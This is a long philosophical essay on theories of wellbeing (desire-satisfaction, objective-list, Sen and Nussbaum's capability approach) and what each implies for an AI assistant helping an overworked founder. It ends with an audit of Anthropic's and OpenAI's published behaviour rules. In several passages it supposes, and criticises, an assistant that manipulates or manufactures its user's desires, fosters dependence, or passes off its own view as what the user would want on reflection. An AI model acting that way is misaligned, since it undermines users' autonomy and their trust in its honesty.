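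Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have everyone affected negotiate the standards for a good assistant, then train a general-purpose assistant to meet them. They suggest that a good assistant admits it may not know what the user wants. When the user faces a hard choice, it helps them understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It also pays attention to the values behind a request and lets those values change without manipulating them.

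*Position* (2026), which argues that AI should follow people's aspirations instead of their flaws, makes the same objection to preferences. But it adds that negotiating standards may not solve the problem, because negotiators with harmful values may choose standards that endorse those values.

Pattison (2025), in *The Non-Ideal Turn in AI Alignment*, defends training on preferences. Political philosophers disagree about whether reformers need a picture of the perfectly just society before they can improve their own. Pattison thinks neither reformers nor AI developers need one. In a later version of the argument, Pattison counts the lack of fixed principles and the continual updating as strengths, because they let developers compare options, reduce obvious harms and revise. The GPT-4o episode partly supports this. OpenAI reversed a bad update within days without a theory of the good life,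 and user feedback was among the signs it was watching. But users in the trial had liked the model, and OpenAI judged it a failure by its own expectations for the model's behavior.

A desire theorist can also accept many of the criticisms. If ratings are poor evidence of what people want, assistants need better evidence, but wellbeing could still consist in getting what one wants. This reply doesn't resolve the problem of options that people cannot rank or changes of heart that no fact explains, since both would remain even if an assistant knew every desire.

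### Mistaken, manufactured and remote desires

Desires based on simple mistakes cause the account little trouble. Suppose the founder wants to send the deck at once, unaware of an error in its revenue forecast. On the informed version, the assistant should point out the error. Heathwood argues that the simple version leads to the same advice, because satisfying a mistaken desire can be good in itself and still frustrate stronger desires later. Eating the cherry pie spoils tomorrow's hike, and sending the deck now could lose the founder the investment. On the simple version, the assistant needs to predict the consequences, and that prediction is easier to check than a theory of the founder's ideal self.

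The account is less helpful when knowing the facts doesn't change what a person wants. John Rawls imagined a gifted person whose aim in life is to count blades of grass in park squares. If that person knows all the alternatives and still wants to count grass, a desire theorist has to accept that grass-counting is good for them.

Desires that an assistant has produced are harder still to handle. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form their preferences partly through interaction, so a measure of satisfied preferences cannot distinguish systems that respect people from systems that have shaped what people want. Suppose an assistant offers every evening to plan the founder's next day. After three months, the founder gives the feature five stars and no longer wants to plan a day alone, a change the founder might have found alarming at the start.

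It is reasonable to tell the founder how the desire arose and check whether it survives, though people can be content with a dependence they understand. The account also cannot reject every desire that someone else produced, since teachers and friends produce some of the best ones. People adapt their preferences to what is available even when nobody manipulates them.

Some desires concern matters remote from the person's own life. Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with a disease believed to be fatal and strongly wanting them to recover. The stranger does recover, but the two never meet again and Parfit never learns of it. On the unrestricted account, Parfit's life has gone better, which he found implausible. Some theorists therefore count only desires about the person's own life, but that excludes a football supporter's desire for the team to win, even if the supporter cares about nothing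 more. Others count only what the person becomes aware of, which implies that a spouse's secret affair does no harm. If believing that one has what one wants is enough, undetected flattery becomes acceptable again.

Now that assistants work in the background, it matters more whether people have to know that a desire has been satisfied to benefit from it. Suppose a founder badly wants a former colleague's business to survive, and the founder's assistant comes across news that it has. On the unrestricted version of the desire-satisfaction account, the founder has already benefited. If awareness is necessary, the founder benefits only when the assistant passes on the news.

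### Who does the idealising

The further the assistant moves from actual desires towards ideal ones, the more it has to guess. Nobody can look up what the founder would want after full reflection. A language model that tries to predict this will draw on what people in its training data have said and on its makers' ideas of sensible behaviour, so it will probably predict that the founder would want more sleep. If the assistant then says "You would want to rest if you thought about it", it is presenting its own opinion as the founder's. The founder will also find this harder to dispute than an openly stated opinion, because the assistant can treat any disagreement as a sign that the founder hasn't thought about it enough.

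Philosophers face the same temptation. They can stop the ideal adviser from being spiteful by stipulating that it aims only at the person's wellbeing, but this makes the theory circular, because it then defines what is good for people as whatever somebody who wants what is good for them would want. Heathwood reports a similar suspicion that people who feel sure nobody fully informed would count blades of grass may have decided in advance which desires are worth having. A phrase such as "endorse on reflection", which appears in Anthropic's constitution for Claude, carries the same risk unless it is clear who does the reflecting.

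The assistant can avoid much of this by naming the fact that it thinks would change the user's mind. If the founder is staying up to add twenty slides and has mentioned that the meeting lasts fifteen minutes, the assistant can point out that there won't be time to show them. The founder can then decide, and the assistant doesn't have to predict what they would want if they had considered this. If the assistant can't name such a fact, it is offering its own view about how to live and should say so. This works less well for knowledge that a sentence can't convey. Sidgwick wanted the ideal forecast to be emotional as well as intellectual, and a founder who has read about burnout may still have no idea what it is like.

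On this account, the assistant by default finishes the deck, points out the error in the forecast, and mentions sleep only where it affects something the founder has shown they want, such as being sharp for the meeting. If the founder keeps working after that, the assistant doesn't mention sleep again.

Users can also do some of the idealising in advance. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes guidance that users authorise, to align their actions with their longer-term goals, from goals that someone else defines or enforces for them. On a quiet Sunday, the founder could tell the assistant to object to any request for slides after midnight. If the assistant then objected at 2 a.m., it would be following the founder's own instruction, which the founder could still withdraw on the spot.

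An assistant that knows someone's aspirations in that much detail is also well placed to exploit them. Queloz raised this worry about AI advisers built around their users' aspirations. Lang (2025), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, replies that the proposed design should rule out interference by third parties as long as developers follow it, but the founder cannot check whether they do.

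## The objective-list account: serving goods that hold for everyone

An assistant might manipulate the founder, who never finds out and stays content. Hedonists have trouble saying what is wrong with this, and so do desire theorists if the manipulation also changes what the founder wants. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, describes objective-list theories, on which being manipulated can be bad for people whatever they feel or want. His other examples of bad things include being betrayed, deceived, or deprived of liberty or dignity. The good things might include knowledge, rational activity, developing one's abilities, being a good parent and being aware of true beauty.

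A desire theorist can agree that deception is bad for people, but will say it is bad because they want to avoid it. On the list account, people want to avoid deception because it is bad for them. This is a claim about value that no record of what people feel or choose can settle, so a company that adopts a list has to defend its own judgement about what is worth having.

### Four lists

The legal philosopher John Finnis listed seven goods in 1980, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural Law Tradition in Ethics* presents his list alongside several others. Fletcher (2013), in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, and Reichlin (2025), in *The Desirability of the Good*, each propose six goods. Social scientists need lists too; *The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 202,898 people in 22 countries and scored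 them on six areas of life.

| | Finnis | Fletcher | Reichlin | VanderWeele and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Close relationships | Friendship | Friendship | Friendship and other affective relationships | Relationships |
| Health | Life | – | Health | Health |
| Pleasure or happiness | – | Pleasure, happiness | – | Happiness |
| Knowledge | Knowledge | – | Knowledge | – |
| Achievement | – | Achievement | Achievement | – |
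| Beauty | Aesthetic appreciation | – | Aesthetic experience | – |
| Running one's own life | Practical reasonableness | – | Autonomy or freedom | – |
| Character or self-respect | – | Virtue, self-respect | – | Character |
| Religion or meaning | Religion | – | – | Meaning |
| Play | Play | – | – | – |
| Money | – | – | – | Financial security |

Only close relationships appear in all four columns. Some goods are missing from a column because they are counted under another good. Fletcher, for example, suggests leaving knowledge out because, where it seems good for someone, the good is really achieving a goal or exercising a virtue. The disagreement about pleasure is more than a difference in classification. Reichlin doubts that pleasure belongs on the list, since it rarely gives lasting satisfaction. On a list without pleasure, the founder's enjoyment of tonight's work adds nothing to wellbeing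 by itself.

The word "relationships" can also cover different things. VanderWeele and colleagues measure relationships by asking people how far they agree with statements such as "I am content with my friendships and relationships." A founder who has dropped every friend and is content with that could score 10 out of 10, despite having none of this good on Fletcher's list. A company that borrowed the survey's questions would measure how satisfied people are with the items on the list, which brings back much of what the list was meant to replace.

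### Lists with and without an explanation

Fletcher separates theories that list what is good for people from theories that explain why it is good. The Ten Commandments list wrong acts, whereas the divine-command theory explains what makes an act wrong. Fletcher's own theory only lists goods, and Fletcher thinks the same is true of hedonism, which lists only pleasure. According to hedonism, pleasure is good even for an ascetic, who may dread it as a danger to the soul. The desire account explains what makes things good without naming any of them.

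Perfectionists explain the items on their lists by human nature. In the theory Thomas Hurka developed from Aristotle's ideas, what completes a person depends on what kind of thing a person is, just as it does for an oak. If acquiring knowledge is part of human nature, knowledge is good even for people with no curiosity. *Artificial Persons* (2026) cites Hurka for the view that developing one's capacities is good for a person whatever their attitudes.

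The explanation matters in cases that a list doesn't clearly cover. Say the founder could learn to build financial models but would rather have the assistant do it every time. Fletcher's list doesn't settle whether the assistant should teach the skill, because the founder can achieve plenty without it. A perfectionist has a reason to prefer teaching, since the founder would otherwise leave a capacity undeveloped. An assistant that applied this reasoning consistently would keep teaching people who hadn't asked to be taught.

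Reichlin objects that perfectionists usually rely on a disputed theory of human nature and a single ideal of how to live. A bare list needs neither, so people with different outlooks can accept it more easily, but it gives them less basis for settling disagreements about an item.

### From a list to a default

With an objective list, the assistant can presume some of what it would have to find out under the hedonic and desire accounts. If friendship is good for everyone, the assistant can presume that it would be good for this founder, and only has to find out whether the founder has too little of it. So a list gives the assistant reasons to raise matters that the user hasn't mentioned. Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, points out that most items on these lists are things people want and enjoy anyway. The accounts can still differ on what the assistant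 should bring up with somebody who has talked only about slides.

Adding or removing one item on the list can change what the assistant does. Suppose the founder asks it to plan the next three months and make room for investor meetings. The calendar contains a weekly dinner with two old friends, which the founder doesn't mention. If the list consists of health, knowledge and achievement, the assistant protects the founder's sleep but moves or drops the dinner like any other appointment. If the list also includes close relationships, the assistant has a reason to keep the dinner, or at least to mention that the plan removes the only regular time with friends. If health were not on the list, the assistant would protect sleep only as far as tiredness hurts the work.

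Including or omitting one item can also change how countries rank in real data. VanderWeele and colleagues take no position on whether money is part of wellbeing or a means to it, so they publish scores with and without financial security. Including it moves India from 12th to 19th of the 22 countries and Hong Kong from 16th to 11th, even though Hong Kong's score falls slightly, from 7.17 to 7.12 out of 10.

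### Weighing the goods

Those scores are plain averages, as *Childhood Bereavement, Adverse and Positive Childhood Experiences, and Flourishing* explains in applying the same index to young adults in China. Equal weighting isn't neutral, because it implies that a point of health is worth exactly as much as a point of friendship. Fletcher leaves open both how to weight the goods and whether a good life needs some minimum of certain ones.

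The invented scores below describe two futures for the founder, who can keep working 80 hours a week at the company or take an ordinary job.

| | Company | Ordinary job |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Achievement | 9 | 2 |
| Knowledge | 7 | 4 |
| Health | 5 | 8 |
| Friendship | 2 | 8 |
| Average with equal weights | 5.75 | 5.5 |
| Average with friendship counted twice | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| At least 3 on every good? | No (friendship) | No (achievement) |

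The company scores higher with equal weights, but the job scores higher if friendship counts twice. Neither life meets a minimum of 3 on every good, but both meet a minimum of 2. The founder's prospects are the same in every row, so whoever sets the weights decides whether the assistant has a reason to mention the job.

A default based on a minimum has the assistant look for whatever is missing instead of favouring one life. It might mention friends to the founder who stays and a project to the founder who leaves. This seems better suited to an assistant, which can notice a lapsed friendship far more easily than it can score a whole life.

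Finnis would reject the entire calculation because he thinks instances of the basic goods are incommensurable, meaning that none is worth more than, less than or the same as another. An assistant that followed Finnis could describe what the founder would give up either way, but could not say which loss was greater. Reichlin doesn't rank the goods either, but concludes that different people can give them different priorities, and that a life can go well with one of them almost absent. That counts against a strict minimum for each good and in favour of letting users set the weights.

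### Whether the list is arbitrary

Critics ask why a list should contain, for example, friendship and knowledge rather than play and religion. Fletcher replies that all explanation stops somewhere, and that hedonists cannot say much about why pleasure is good either. Rice (2013) argues in *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being* that the goods need not share any underlying feature.

Fletcher also proposes a test that compares two people who have exactly the same goods, except that one has something extra, such as more knowledge. If that person seems better off, knowledge may belong on the list, and if extra friendship seems to make no difference, friendship may have to come off it. Fletcher counts these judgements as evidence but allows that further argument can overturn them, because people may be thinking of how useful knowledge is rather than whether it is good in itself. A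 company that ran the test would also be relying on the intuitions of whoever took part, probably its own staff.

Reichlin thinks there is a principle behind the list, which is that its items are desirable. A good is desirable if it meets five conditions:

- Most people want it most of the time.
- Most people who get it welcome it, even if they hadn't wanted it.
- The satisfaction it gives lasts.
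- People who have it without noticing can come to appreciate it.
- People miss it deeply once they lose it.

On the objective-list account, people's desires are evidence that something is good, but they don't make it good. Health belongs on the list because illness makes its value obvious, even though healthy people seldom think about it. Revenge does not belong because the satisfaction soon fades.

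A company could check much of this by asking people in different countries. But the conditions seem too broad. Reichlin argues that health is good in itself because it meets all five, and the same argument would seem to apply to financial security. Most people want it, are glad to have it, stay glad and miss it badly when they lose it, yet they generally value it for what it makes possible.

### Goods that leave a person cold

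Railton holds that a good must appeal in some way to the person it benefits. This is a problem for objective lists, because even a well-justified list may include things that don't appeal to a particular person at all. If the founder has gone to dinners with friends for years and felt nothing, it sounds odd to insist that next Thursday's dinner will help.

*Artificial Persons* notes that some objective theorists deny that people must have a positive attitude toward a good to benefit from it. Fletcher instead chooses goods that already involve such an attitude. Nobody can be friends with a person they don't care about, or achieve something they weren't aiming at. If the founder is really indifferent to the dinners, they aren't friendship and don't count as a good on the list. This works for Fletcher's six goods, but not for health, which people can have without caring about it.

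Reichlin replies that most people who don't want one of these goods will come to value it once they have tried it. Many shy people, for example, don't want friends until somebody persuades them to try making some. Reichlin accepts that some reasonable people never come to value friendship, but holds that this doesn't make it any less good.

This is plausible as a claim about people in general, but an assistant could easily misuse it. The founder cannot refute "You'd like it if you tried" at 2 a.m., just as they could not refute predictions about what a wiser founder would want. The assistant could reasonably make that suggestion once. If the founder answers that they have tried and it did nothing for them, the assistant should accept this, because Reichlin's argument relies on just that kind of experience.

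Hybrid accounts avoid the problem by counting a good only if the person also likes it. Parfit ends with a suggestion of this kind, that what is good for people may be to have knowledge, mutual love, rational activity and an awareness of beauty while strongly wanting just these things. Having them or wanting them might be worth little or nothing alone, because the value of a whole need not be the sum of the values of its parts. In the example above, if the ordinary job brought friends the founder didn't care about, friendship would count as 0 instead of 8, and the equal-weight average would fall from 5.5 to 3.5.

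On a hybrid account, the assistant can still raise friendship unprompted, since the founder may take to it, but it has no reason to persist once the founder clearly hasn't. The drawback is that Parfit's version gives no value to pleasure in many things outside the list, so an hour spent happily on a silly phone game might count for nothing. Few people would want an assistant they talk to every day to make that judgement. A company could avoid this by counting pleasure as a good in its own right and applying the hybrid condition only to the other items.

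### One company's list

An assistant built on Finnis's list would have a reason to raise religion with every user who lacked it. In VanderWeele and colleagues' data, people who attended religious services more than once a week averaged 7.67 out of 10 for flourishing, compared with 6.86 for people who never went. This difference doesn't show that attending services makes people flourish, and many users would object to an assistant that recommended attending even if it did. VanderWeele and colleagues left a spiritual domain out of their index, and they remark that the world's religions are less likely to agree on one.

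Laukkonen and colleagues warn that large AI systems which assume a single doctrine will spread one culture's dominance. They suggest organisations could start from values that recur across many cultures, such as safety, relationships, agency, making sense of one's life and taking part in a moral community. VanderWeele and colleagues also consider common ground a reasonable starting point.

Users can also correct the mistakes of a short list more easily than those of a full one. Someone who cares about beauty can ask about it if the short list leaves it out, whereas a full list that wrongly includes religion makes the assistant bring up religion with people who never asked.

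People agree on a short list of goods partly because its terms are vague. Two users may both value relationships, though one means duty to parents and the other means a circle of friends, and the assistant has to act on some interpretation of the word. Laukkonen and colleagues concede that interpretations differ widely and that some traditions rank such values below collective stability. They leave open who has the standing to define flourishing.

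Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, propose offering this kind of help in a mode that users opt into, with stated objectives, reasons for any pushback and a way to overrule it. A founder who wanted a coach with firm views on friendship and health could choose one. People who don't choose still get the default, and the case for a short list is strongest for them.

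People may agree most easily on the part of an objective list that covers what is bad for them. An assistant can avoid deceiving, manipulating or demeaning the founder without commenting on how the founder lives.

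## The capability account: serving what people are free to do and be

On the capability account, the options open to the founder matter more than how the founder actually lives. A company that adopts this account doesn't have to decide whether 80-hour weeks are good for people, but its assistant needs some idea of whether the founder could work fewer hours.

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen developed the account because he thought both income and satisfaction were poor guides to how people are doing. Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, compares two poor people. One has more money and eats more but is worse nourished because of a fast metabolism and a parasitic disease. Judging by income would wrongly rank that person as better off. Judging by satisfaction fails in another of Sen's examples, where a person is poor, exploited, overworked and ill but content because of religion,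 propaganda or cultural pressure.

### From resources to capability sets

Sen starts with resources, such as money, food or a bicycle. He uses the term "functionings" for what people do or become with them, such as getting around or being well nourished. How much functioning a person gets from a resource depends on conversion factors, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) sorts into personal, social and environmental. A bicycle is of little use to someone who never learned to ride (personal), a woman whose neighbours won't tolerate women cycling (social), or anyone who lives in a place without decent roads (environmental).

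A person's capability set contains all the combinations of functionings open to them. The Encyclopedia's example is a poor single parent who could take a job that feeds the family or stay at home and look after the children properly, but could not do both. A list of separate opportunities would not show this conflict.

Basu and López-Calva (2002), in *Functionings and Capabilities*, set out Sen's notation:

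*b* = *f*(*c*(*x*))

Here *x* is the person's resources, and *c* turns these into their useful characteristics, as a bicycle offers transport. One way the person could use those characteristics is *f*, and *b* lists the functionings that result. The capability set *Q* collects every *b* within reach:

*Q* = { *f*(*c*(*x*)) : *f* in *F*, *x* in *X* }

*X* is the set of all bundles of resources a person could get, and *F* is the set of all ways that person could use them.

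Suppose the founder and a co-founder draw the same salary and each have 12 free hours a week. The invented figures below show how many of those hours each would need for three things.

| | Founder | Co-founder | Reason for the difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keeping fit | 4 | 6 | The co-founder has a bad knee and has to use a distant pool |
| Seeing friends | 4 | 8 | The co-founder's friends live across the city, with poor transport |
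| Learning the local language | 4 | 6 | Immigration rules bar the co-founder from the free class |

The founder can do all three in exactly 12 hours, so all eight combinations are open, including doing none of them. The co-founder can do any one, but the only pair that fits is fitness and the language. Writing 1 for yes and 0 for no, in the order of the table, the co-founder's capability set is:

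*Q* = { (0,0,0), (1,0,0), (0,1,0), (0,0,1), (1,0,1) }

The co-founder has to give up the other two things to see friends. An assistant given only their salaries and free hours might tell both people that 12 hours is plenty for a social life.

### Fasting and starving

Suppose both spend their time on fitness and the language and see no friends. Their functionings are identical, (1,0,1), but the founder could have seen friends and the co-founder could not. In *Freedom of Choice*, Sen (1987) compares a person who is fasting with one who is starving. They may be equally undernourished, but only the person fasting could have eaten. People who are alone by choice differ in the same way from people who have nobody to see.

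Sen marks the contrast by writing *x*/*S* for choosing *x* from the set *S*. If *S* shrinks to *T*, the person may still end up with *x*, but *x*/*T* is a different outcome. In standard economics, a consumer loses nothing when every option except the chosen one disappears. Sen thinks that choosing may itself be a valuable functioning, and that losing the other options can change what people want. Someone who happily picks *The Times* from a full newsstand might refuse to read it if the government banned every other paper. For the same reason, a founder who often goes to bed at eleven might resent an assistant that stopped working at eleven.

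More options do not always mean more capability. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* points out that a tenth brand of washing powder matters far less than the option to vote. Sen also holds that wiping out malaria increases people's capability, even though it adds no options and removes the option of living in a malarial area. A company therefore can't measure capability by counting the suggestions its assistant makes.

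### Who decides which capabilities matter

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum names ten central capabilities:

- living a life of normal length
- bodily health, including adequate food and shelter
- bodily integrity, such as moving about freely and being safe from assault
- using the senses, imagination and thought
- emotions, including being able to love and to grieve
- practical reason, or forming a view of what is good and planning one's life by it
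- affiliation, which covers living with others and having a basis for self-respect
- living with concern for animals, plants and nature
- play
- control over one's environment, through politics, property and work

Nussbaum argues that every government owes each citizen a minimum level of all ten capabilities, because a life without them falls short of human dignity. She wants constitutions to include them and leaves the details to each country. Like Finnis, she treats the items on her list as incommensurable, so plenty of one cannot make up for too little of another. Ratti and Graves (2025) note in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* that it is not clear where the thresholds lie.

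Much of this resembles an objective list, but Nussbaum wants people to be able to have friends and to play, whether or not they do. An assistant that followed her would have no reason to recommend friendship to a founder who could easily have friends and preferred not to.

Sen refuses to endorse "one pre-determined canonical list of capabilities". He thinks the people concerned should choose which capabilities matter through public debate and democratic procedures, and that a philosopher's list pre-empts their decision. Nussbaum's defenders reply that critics misread the political status of her list, and she calls it open to revision. Sen has never explained in detail how the public should choose, and he uses particular selections of capabilities in his own work.

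He does show that people can agree on a lot without agreeing on exact weights. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, four people think literacy is worth a half, a third, a quarter and a fifth as much as health. All four still prefer one unit of literacy and two of health to two of literacy and one of health.

Neither position transfers easily to a company. Nussbaum's thresholds are demands on governments, which can build clinics and pass laws. A company that draws up its own list in private does roughly what Sen objects to, and does it for more people than most governments serve. The company could still use Nussbaum's list as a reminder of the kinds of obstacles its users face, and let each user say which ones matter.

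Sen describes capabilities as freedoms to do and be what people "have reason to value". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three readings of this phrase. It could mean what people have reasoned to be valuable, what they would value after proper reflection or debate, or what is objectively valuable. The second reading brings back the problem of who does the idealising, and the third brings back the objective list.

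### What kind of theory it is

Sen draws two further distinctions, which Frontline's *Capabilities, freedom and human development* presents as a grid of four. The first is between a person's wellbeing and their agency, meaning their pursuit of all the goals they have reason to adopt, including goals that do nothing for their wellbeing. The second is between what they achieve and what they are free to achieve. Suppose the founder's company makes cheap water filters, and she or he cares more about these than about being comfortable.

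| | Achievement | Freedom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wellbeing | The founder is rested and has friends | The founder could be rested and have friends |
| Agency | The filters reach people who need them | The founder is able to get the filters to them |

An 80-hour week may reduce a founder's wellbeing and still serve the founder's goals. Sen argues in *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom* that wellbeing and agency are separate perspectives and that neither can be reduced to the other. So a company that says its assistant "supports capabilities" has not said whether it means the founder's freedom to be well or the founder's freedom to pursue their goals even when doing so reduces their wellbeing.

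The grid also supports the view that capability is a standard for judging people's circumstances rather than an account of what is ultimately good for them. Functionings describe the wellbeing a person has achieved, and capabilities describe the freedom to achieve it. A founder who could rest but never does has the capability to rest but not the functioning. Sen can answer that choosing is part of living well, but the philosopher G. A. Cohen accused him of overestimating "the place of freedom and activity in well-being". Pettit (2001) explains that Sen's wording seems to imply that people benefit only from what they actively bring about, and not from being looked after by others. Pettit agrees that this would be damaging if it were what Sen meant. The malaria example suggests it isn't, since people in that example benefit from something others did.

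Sen claims only to define a class of theories about how to value lives, and he counts happiness as one functioning among many. Researchers have seldom applied the framework to individuals' own decisions. It seems best to treat capability as an answer to the question of what an assistant should provide. A hedonist could accept the same answer, reasoning that people with real options usually find their own way to a pleasant life.

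### The default it implies

Under this account, the assistant finishes the deck, looks for ways to give the founder a real choice about the rest of the night, and lets the founder make it. It might offer a ten-slide version ready in twenty minutes, or draft a message asking the investors for a later slot. It would also point out the error in the revenue forecast and show how to correct it, so the founder could fix the next one without help.

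An option counts only if the person can use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who has the right to vote but lives 200 kilometres from the polling station and has no transport. Moving a meeting is likewise not a real option for a user whose company runs out of cash on Friday. Information also has to be in a form the person can use. A guide to employment law in dense English does little for a user who reads English slowly, but the assistant can rewrite it more simply.

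Functionings are easier to observe than capabilities, because nobody can watch the options a person didn't take. The assistant can often tell that the founder is still working, but not whether the founder could stop. "I have to finish this tonight" might mean that the investors set a deadline or that the founder can't bear to leave things undone. Asking whether the meeting could be moved is a fairly unintrusive way to find out, because the founder can answer by talking about scheduling without having to discuss their character.

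If the founder replies that this is the best year of their life, that does not show they are free to hand off the work, because the overworked person in Sen's example was content too. If the founder adds that a colleague could take over but they would rather do it themselves, the assistant has nothing more to raise. If nobody else knows how to update the forecast, the assistant can offer to write instructions for a colleague.

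This default assumes that the user is able to choose. Most philosophers think that others must directly secure functionings such as being well fed for infants and people with advanced dementia. A founder who is up at 2 a.m. can still choose, but some users in a severe crisis may barely be able to, and giving them more options would not be enough.

### Capability proposals for AI

Ratti and Graves propose judging AI tools by their effect on Nussbaum's central capabilities. A tool is ethically controversial if it reduces any of them, even if it breaks no law. Developers should identify which capabilities the tool affects, such as health for a system that predicts the course of an illness, then examine the conversion factors that determine whether users benefit. Ratti and Graves think this gives developers more to act on than broad principles such as autonomy and justice, which are hard to apply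 in daily work. They also warn against assuming that every new capability is good, since a person could gain the capability to work as a hitman.

Research by Ilse Oosterlaken helps distinguish three effects of technology. It can extend what people are able to do, as bicycles do where there are cycle paths. It can reshape institutions, as telemedicine changes the relationship between patients and doctors. And it can alter people's idea of a capability, as social media has changed what they count as a personal relationship. The last effect may be the hardest for a company to detect. If users come to think of talking to an assistant as companionship, they may not report a lack of companionship even if they see fewer people.

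Ratti (2025), in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, finds similar thinking in a 2019 United Nations roadmap for building up infrastructure, data, human capabilities, and laws and policies based on human rights, especially in poorer countries. These proposals concern tools and policies rather than conversations. They would help a company decide whether an assistant is good for nurses or rural schools, but offer little guidance on what the assistant should add to a reply about slides.

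### Advice, overload and lost skills

If the founder asks outright whether to keep going or go to bed, an assistant that only lays out both options has failed to help. Under the capability account, one life is better than another if it has more of something valuable and no less of anything else. But the co-founder has to choose between seeing friends and having both fitness and the language, and those options can't be ranked until somebody decides how much weight each good gets. An assistant that gives advice here is relying on the user's wishes, a prediction about their mood, or its makers' list of goods.

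The account also has trouble when one person's options depend on another's. Two spouses with small children may each be free to take a demanding job, but only if the other doesn't. The founder's freedom to work until 2 a.m. may rest on a partner who gets up with the baby. An assistant that widens its user's options can narrow those of someone who isn't in the conversation.

Extra options can also leave people worse off by their own standards. Basu and López-Calva describe a model by Carmen Herrero in which a person's utility depends on the goods they consume as well as on their functionings, so their capability set can grow while their utility falls. The model shows that this can happen, but not how often. The same thing might happen with an assistant. Seven ways to restructure a pitch deck take time to read, and a tired founder may choose badly among them, so one good option is usually more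 useful late at night. And once investors learn that founders can produce a new deck overnight, they may start asking for one by morning, which makes it harder for founders to say no.

The hardest problem for this default is that help can weaken the skill it replaces. Suppose the founder could once build a financial model alone in four hours. With the assistant it takes ten minutes, but after a year of this the founder would need eight hours to do it alone. The founder's capability set is larger than before while the assistant is available, but smaller during an outage or after a price rise the company can't afford. Nussbaum distinguishes a person's internal abilities from their combined capability, which also depends on their circumstances. Here the founder's internal abilities shrink while their combined capability grows. Whether the founder is better or worse off depends partly on how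 secure their access to the assistant is, and the assistant's makers know more about that than the founder does.

A perfectionist would have the assistant teach the skill regardless. On the capability account, the assistant can mention once that the skill may fade and offer to work through the model together, and the founder can decline. But skills and health need regular use or care, so a free choice tonight can remove options next year. A founder who works until they collapse will have fewer choices afterwards, and someone who valued capabilities above all could use this to justify pressing for rest every night. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even a theory built on capabilities may have to promote some functionings directly, which makes it more paternalistic. The assistant can minimize this paternalism by naming the particular option at risk, such as being fit to run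 the company in the spring, and leaving the decision to the founder.

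## What the published rules for Claude and ChatGPT already assume

Anthropic and OpenAI have published rules for how their assistants should behave. Between them, the two companies draw on all four accounts of wellbeing, but they rarely say which one a given sentence relies on. A reader can usually tell by asking what would have to be true of the user for the assistant to have succeeded.

### How to audit a behaviour document

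An auditor starts by marking every sentence about what is good or bad for the user. Sentences about harm to other people don't count. Sentences about how far the assistant may go for the user's own good get a separate mark, because they concern paternalism and fit any account. The auditor then asks what would make each remaining sentence true:

- The user feels good, or better than before (hedonic).
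- The user gets what they want, or what they would want if they were informed (desire-satisfaction).
- The user has something such as health or friendship, whatever they think of it (objective-list).
- The user is able to do or be something, whether or not they choose it (capability).

When a sentence seems to fit two accounts of wellbeing, an invented case can show which one it assumes. Anthropic wrote in its January 2026 constitution for Claude that people should leave their conversations "feeling better off". Suppose the founder leaves delighted with a deck whose revenue forecast contains an error that the assistant noticed but didn't mention. The assistant has met this standard because the founder feels better off, so the sentence is hedonic. The silence would break Anthropic's honesty rules, but the auditor classifies each sentence separately to find where the sentences conflict.

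Some sentences can't be classified because they use "wellbeing", "flourishing" or "best interests" without defining the term. The auditor should record these sentences as undetermined.

An audit also covers only what a company has published on a particular date. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, compared the system prompts for two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1. Anthropic had dropped rules against thanking users for reaching out and against inviting them to keep talking, so an audit of the older prompt would have found protections against dependence that the newer one lacks. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about ending abusive conversations, its reply described rules that are not in the published prompt and attributed them to other blocks of instructions added to the session.

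### What the sentences assume

The table below covers two texts from Anthropic and two from OpenAI. The Anthropic texts are the constitution and *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), which contains the model's standing instructions as of 1 September. The OpenAI texts are *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), a short public statement of aims, and the Model Spec. The entries for the Model Spec come from the version of 29 October 2026, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and summarised in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

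| Text | Passage | What would make it true | Account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constitution | Immediate desires | The user gets what they asked for | Desire (present) |
| Constitution | Final goals | The aim behind the request succeeds | Desire (underlying) |
| Constitution | Autonomy | The user decides about their own life | Concerns paternalism |
| Constitution | Wellbeing | Depends on what the word means | Undetermined |
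| Constitution | Reliance a person "would endorse on reflection" | The user would approve after thinking it over | Desire (informed) |
| Constitution | People leave "feeling better off" | The user feels better | Hedonic |
| Constitution | "Humanity's accumulated wisdom" about being good for someone | The user has honesty and connection, and isn't flattered or isolated | Objective-list |
| Claude's prompt | No support for self-destructive behaviour, even on request | The user avoids addiction, self-harm and the like | Objective-list |
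| Claude's prompt | Facts for legal and financial decisions | The user can decide for themselves | Capability or informed desire |
| Claude's prompt | The user is "happy" and approaches things "in a healthy way" | Both of these hold | Hedonic and objective-list |
| Model Spec | Helping people pursue "what matters to them" | The user's own aims succeed | Desire (underlying) |
| Model Spec | Considering how the user might respond to overlooked consequences | The user would still want it once informed | Desire (informed) |
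| Model Spec | Strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act | The user can do more for themselves | Capability |
| 2025 statement | Thriving "in all the ways you want" | The user thrives by their own standards | Desire |
| 2025 statement | Leaving "having done what you came for" | The user finished the task | Desire (present) |

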